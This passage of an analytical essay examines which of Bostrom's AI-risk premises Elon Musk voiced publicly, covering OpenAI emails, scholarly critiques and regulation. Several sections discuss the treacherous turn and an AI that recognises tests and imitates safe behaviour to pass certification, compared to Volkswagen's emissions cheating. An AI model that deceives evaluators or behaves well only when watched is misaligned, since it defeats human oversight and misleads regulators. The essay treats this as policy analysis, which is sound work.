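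Musk said nothing in public about what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only while it is weak. The closest he came was his "Trojan Horse" remark about DeepMind's access to Google's servers, since the soldiers in the horse hid their hostility. But Musk was worried that a software update would give the AI more control, which is a worry about access rather than deception. Similarly, the magician in his demon analogy trusts the pentagram because he underestimates the demon's strength, not because the demon has pretended to be tame.

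These two gaps left him without a reply to the two most popular objections. LeCun said that people who fear robot takeovers are projecting a human wish to dominate. The reply to this is instrumental convergence, because control can be useful to a machine that has no such wish. Nye and Obama both argued that someone could pull the plug, and the reply to that is the treacherous turn. Musk's audiences never got to judge whether these replies are correct.

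### How much his silence proves

Musk may have believed much more than he said. Oxford Martin School reprints the tweet in which he called *Superintelligence* worth reading, and someone who recommends a book can reasonably leave the details to it. He had also talked at length with Bostrom, sat beside him at Asilomar and paid for research on machines that accept correction. His answer at MIT, which Salon's *We're summoning the demon* (2014) prints in full, is about a hundred words long, too short to state ten premises.

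If Musk left the treacherous turn out of one short answer, that is only weak evidence that he did not accept it. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that there is a 50 per cent chance he accepted it, and that someone who accepts it leaves it out of a short answer 95 per cent of the time. After one answer that omits it, the probability that he accepted it falls only to 49 per cent. After twenty such answers, it would fall to 26 per cent if he had decided afresh each time what to mention. But he told the same few stories repeatedly, so the true figure should be higher.

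Musk had more room to explain his views in private emails, but the absence of a premise from them is weak evidence that he rejected it. Lawyers and OpenAI chose which emails to release for a dispute about money and control, and some passages are blacked out. In a comment under the published collection, one reader suggests that powerful people discuss such ideas by phone to avoid a paper trail. Another replies that Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom and that OpenAI's founders had long, reflective discussions from the start.

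Musk's actions are better evidence. Founding OpenAI to spread AI widely makes sense if he thought the problem was who owned AI, and much less sense if he expected every owner to lose control of it. Most likely, he knew the missing premises but gave them little weight when he chose remedies. A newly discovered interview could overturn a verdict of "absent" but not one of "stated".

### The warning he reversed

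Musk contradicted Bostrom most directly on openness. Bostrom's view on this is not among the ten premises, but it follows from the one about racing. However, Bostrom's book made only a few remarks on the subject, and his full paper came out after OpenAI launched. Musk also accepted limits on openness within a month of the launch, when he answered "Yup" to Sutskever.

Musk continued to defend wide distribution in principle. In April 2016 the journalist Maureen Dowd asked for his reaction to Zuckerberg, who had called his fears "hysterical". Musk wrote back to his assistant that a powerful technology is always "a double-edged sword" and that nobody should assume AI had only one edge. He cited Microsoft's chatbot Tay as evidence and concluded that power over AI should be "widely distributed". Tay is a poor example for that conclusion. Microsoft put it on Twitter in March 2016, users taught it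 to post racist abuse, and the company withdrew it in less than a day. It went wrong because anyone could influence it, but the damage was small because one company could switch it off.

The sword image also differs from the demon image because a sword does what its owner wants, so all that matters is who holds it.

### What he added

Musk feared concentrated power before he read *Superintelligence*. In Isaacson's account, which appeared in Time, Musk heard at the end of 2013, more than six months before Bostrom's book came out, that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the deal, and they spoke to Hassabis on Skype for an hour. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk said, meaning Larry Page.

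At Asilomar, Musk quoted Lord Acton, the Victorian historian, as saying that freedom consists in the distribution of power and despotism in its concentration. This maxim helps only while people, rather than AI, hold the power. Musk's warning about an immortal dictator combines this liberal distrust of power with Bostrom's idea of a decisive lead. This is his most original contribution to the argument, although Caplan had already asked whether a tyranny could last forever.

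Musk also added a call for a regulator. Bostrom had forecast that states might nationalise AI projects but did not recommend an agency. The addition fills a gap in the argument, because research on control does not stop a careless competitor, and an agency might. Musk's private plans were less settled than his speeches. Six days after speaking to the governors in Providence, he sent Brockman and Sutskever a news report about China's plan to lead in AI and wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied with a path for OpenAI from non-profit to company to "Government project", with no date for the last step. Musk proposed a conversation and did not comment on that step in the email. In Providence he had dismissed the worry that rules would drive work to China, but he had not mentioned that a laboratory might end up belonging to the state.

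His third addition was joining AI to the brain, an idea Bostrom had already considered and rejected. At Asilomar Musk made it one of two conditions for a good future, the other being that anyone who wanted AI could have it. He said people needed a faster way to communicate than "meat sticks", meaning fingers. The bandwidth figures do not support this claim, and the brain link is the weakest of his additions.

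Of Musk's additions, the idea that AI could start a war through false information has held up best. Bostrom had listed social manipulation among the abilities of a superintelligence, but Musk described a sequence of events that the governors could picture and that didn't require superintelligence. Emerj, a firm that publishes research on AI, guesses that Musk took his demon metaphor from *Daemon*, a novel by Daniel Suarez that came up in replies to his August 2014 tweet. In the novel, a dead game designer's program manipulates people and companies through computer networks. The plot is closer to Musk's war story than to his demon metaphor, but there is little evidence that he borrowed from it.

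### Future generations and research on control

Bostrom worries about extinction partly because it would prevent future people from living. He estimated that the reachable universe could support at least $10^{58}$ human lives if minds ran on computers. Musk never used this kind of argument in his warnings. He explained his motive to Page by saying he was "pro-human".

Yet Musk's favourite scenario, an immortal dictator, is much worse than a long-lived dictator only if people born later count. Someone who is 40 when the dictator takes over and lives to 80 spends forty years under the regime whether it lasts fifty years or a million. Musk assumed that future people count without saying so, and most listeners would probably agree. He could have used the same reasoning to explain why extinction is worse than a war that kills nearly everyone, which would have supported his ranking of AI above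 nuclear weapons.

He also said almost nothing about how research on control would work, even though he had funded some. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI should work harder on safety and control, and not settle for the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions. So Musk had privately dismissed other laboratories' safety work, although in 2014 he had credited the leading companies with "great steps" on safety. Brockman also thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years. Musk's replies in the released emails are about Google, money and Tesla.

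Two months later Altman sent Musk the draft of OpenAI's charter. It warned of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised that if a careful project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This promise made Bostrom's recommendation of collaboration a company commitment, and it contradicted the urgency Musk had demanded in 2016. Musk had left the board by then and gave up nothing by agreeing. He replied 51 minutes later with "Sounds fine".

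### What scholars say about his rhetoric

Galanos's *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019) is the most direct study of Musk's role. Galanos calls a commentator like Musk an "expanding expert", somebody with undoubted expertise in one field who speaks with authority in another. The study follows such experts' press statements from 2014 to 2018 and traces their effect on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos finds that AI experts were largely absent from the debate and recommends including them. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos describes Musk and Hawking as popularising doomsday scenarios despite having little or no experience of programming AI.

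The criticism of Musk's credentials is fair, and his lack of them may explain which premises he kept. Those he left out or only hinted at are largely the ones that take longest to explain, and a computer scientist, Omohundro, had supplied much of the reasoning behind one of them. But Musk's lack of credentials does not make the premises false, and Legg and Russell accepted much of the same argument. Musk had a limited effect on policy, changing what officials felt obliged to discuss more than what they decided. American officials mentioned the fear in 2016 and then set it aside, and the House of Lords committee advised against general regulation in 2018.

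*Creating certainty where there is none*, by Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, treats AI as a political concept that influential technology commentators use to mobilise people. The title fits Musk, who called AI "potentially" more dangerous than nuclear weapons in 2014 and "far more dangerous" in 2018 without offering a new argument in between. Journalists also made him sound more certain. Salon wrote that he had "strongly suggested" strict regulations at MIT, above a transcript in which he says he is "increasingly inclined" to think there should be "some" oversight.

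Whether such talk does harm is an open question. Within days of the MIT speech, Vice's *Elon Musk Calling Artificial Intelligence a 'Demon' Could Actually Hurt Research* argued that it could. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats bad public discussion as itself a risk, because a society that cannot talk sensibly about a danger cannot manage it. It names politicisation as one cause of bad discussion, and quotes the astronomer Martin Rees's worry that films about the end of the world make real catastrophes harder to believe in. Musk's references to *The Terminator* and HAL invited that kind of disbelief.

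However, Allan Dafoe, who worked on AI governance at Bostrom's institute, told Metz in 2018 that people could now discuss the risks "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". By then both DeepMind and OpenAI had safety groups. Etzioni, in the same article, still called the worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. Facebook's scandals and AlphaGo also made people take technology's dangers more seriously, so the change Dafoe noticed was not all due to Musk.

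*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers the related complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and lets executives dominate policy. It argues that executives are prominent because they already have power and resources, and that talk of extinction strengthens the case for regulation by widening the range of risks. Musk is an example of the first point. He had built a battery factory in Nevada, and the governors would probably have invited him even if he had never mentioned AI.

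### What the gaps do to his case for regulation

Musk's case for early regulation needs only two of Bostrom's premises: that companies in a race cannot slow down by themselves, and that a failure may be impossible to undo. If both are true, somebody outside the race should have authority over it before a failure happens. The argument does not depend on instrumental convergence or a treacherous turn.

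Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and writer on the Asilomar panel, offered a version of the argument that does not depend on Musk's dates. He said that people who take comfort in the thought that superintelligence may be 50 or 100 years away are assuming they know how long it will take to build it safely. If the safety work takes 60 years and superintelligence takes 50, they are already ten years late. Musk would have been less open to the charge of false alarm if he had argued this way.

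The missing premises matter more to how likely the disaster is. As a rough model, write

$$P = g \times c \times t$$

where $g$ is the chance that a powerful machine has the wrong goals, $c$ the chance that those goals bring it into conflict with people, and $t$ the chance that the fault gets past the tests. Put $g$ at 20 per cent. If people only "happen" to be in the way, $c$ might be 5 per cent, and if a faulty machine cannot hide its faults, $t$ might be 10 per cent. The chance of disaster is then one in a thousand. With instrumental convergence $c$ might be 90 per cent, and with a machine that conceals its aims $t$ might be 95 per cent. The result is about one in six.

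These figures are invented, but they illustrate the dispute. Musk talked as if the danger were closer to one in six, while the premises he gave in public support something closer to one in a thousand. Even the lower figure comes to 7.5 million expected deaths in a world of 7.5 billion, which is enough to justify an agency that collects information but is a much weaker basis for letting that agency halt a whole industry.

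The gaps most weaken the next step in Musk's argument, his proposal that companies wait until regulators were "convinced that it is safe to proceed". Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 systems, of which 200 are dangerous. If 95 per cent of the safe systems pass and 10 per cent of the dangerous ones do, the regulator approves 760 safe systems and 20 dangerous ones. Only 2.6 per cent of the approved systems are dangerous, down from 20 per cent before the test. But if the dangerous systems can predict how a safe system would behave and imitate it, they also pass 95 per cent of the time. The regulator then approves 190 of them, and 20 per cent of the approved systems are dangerous, the same share as before the test.

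The boat-racing program's misbehaviour was easy to see because the program could not detect that it was being watched. Musk's own industry had a harder case. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States whose software recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. On the road some of the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, yet regulators approved them for years. Musk knew about the scandal, having signed an open letter in December 2015 about how Volkswagen should make amends. In Providence, according to e-Discovery Team's transcript, he named the Environmental Protection Agency, one of the agencies Volkswagen deceived, among his own regulators.

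Volkswagen's engineers had programmed the cars to cheat on emissions tests, and the cars had no aims of their own. But a regulator faces the same problem whether a person or a machine is behind the deceptive behaviour. Researchers caught Volkswagen by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test. The equivalent for a superintelligence would be to release it and observe what it does, which would be too dangerous if the first failure is final.

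A regulator that took this seriously could still demand reports, keep powerful systems off the internet, and allow only small increases in ability at a time. But it could not honestly certify a system as safe just because the system had behaved well. Musk's pause would last until researchers found other evidence of safety, perhaps by learning to read a system's aims from its inner workings. That might take decades, but on Tesla's earnings call he had called it a straw man to say he wanted to stop AI development. The alternative was to make progress on controlling AI a condition for going ahead. Musk had been paying for research on control since 2015, but he did not mention it to the governors.
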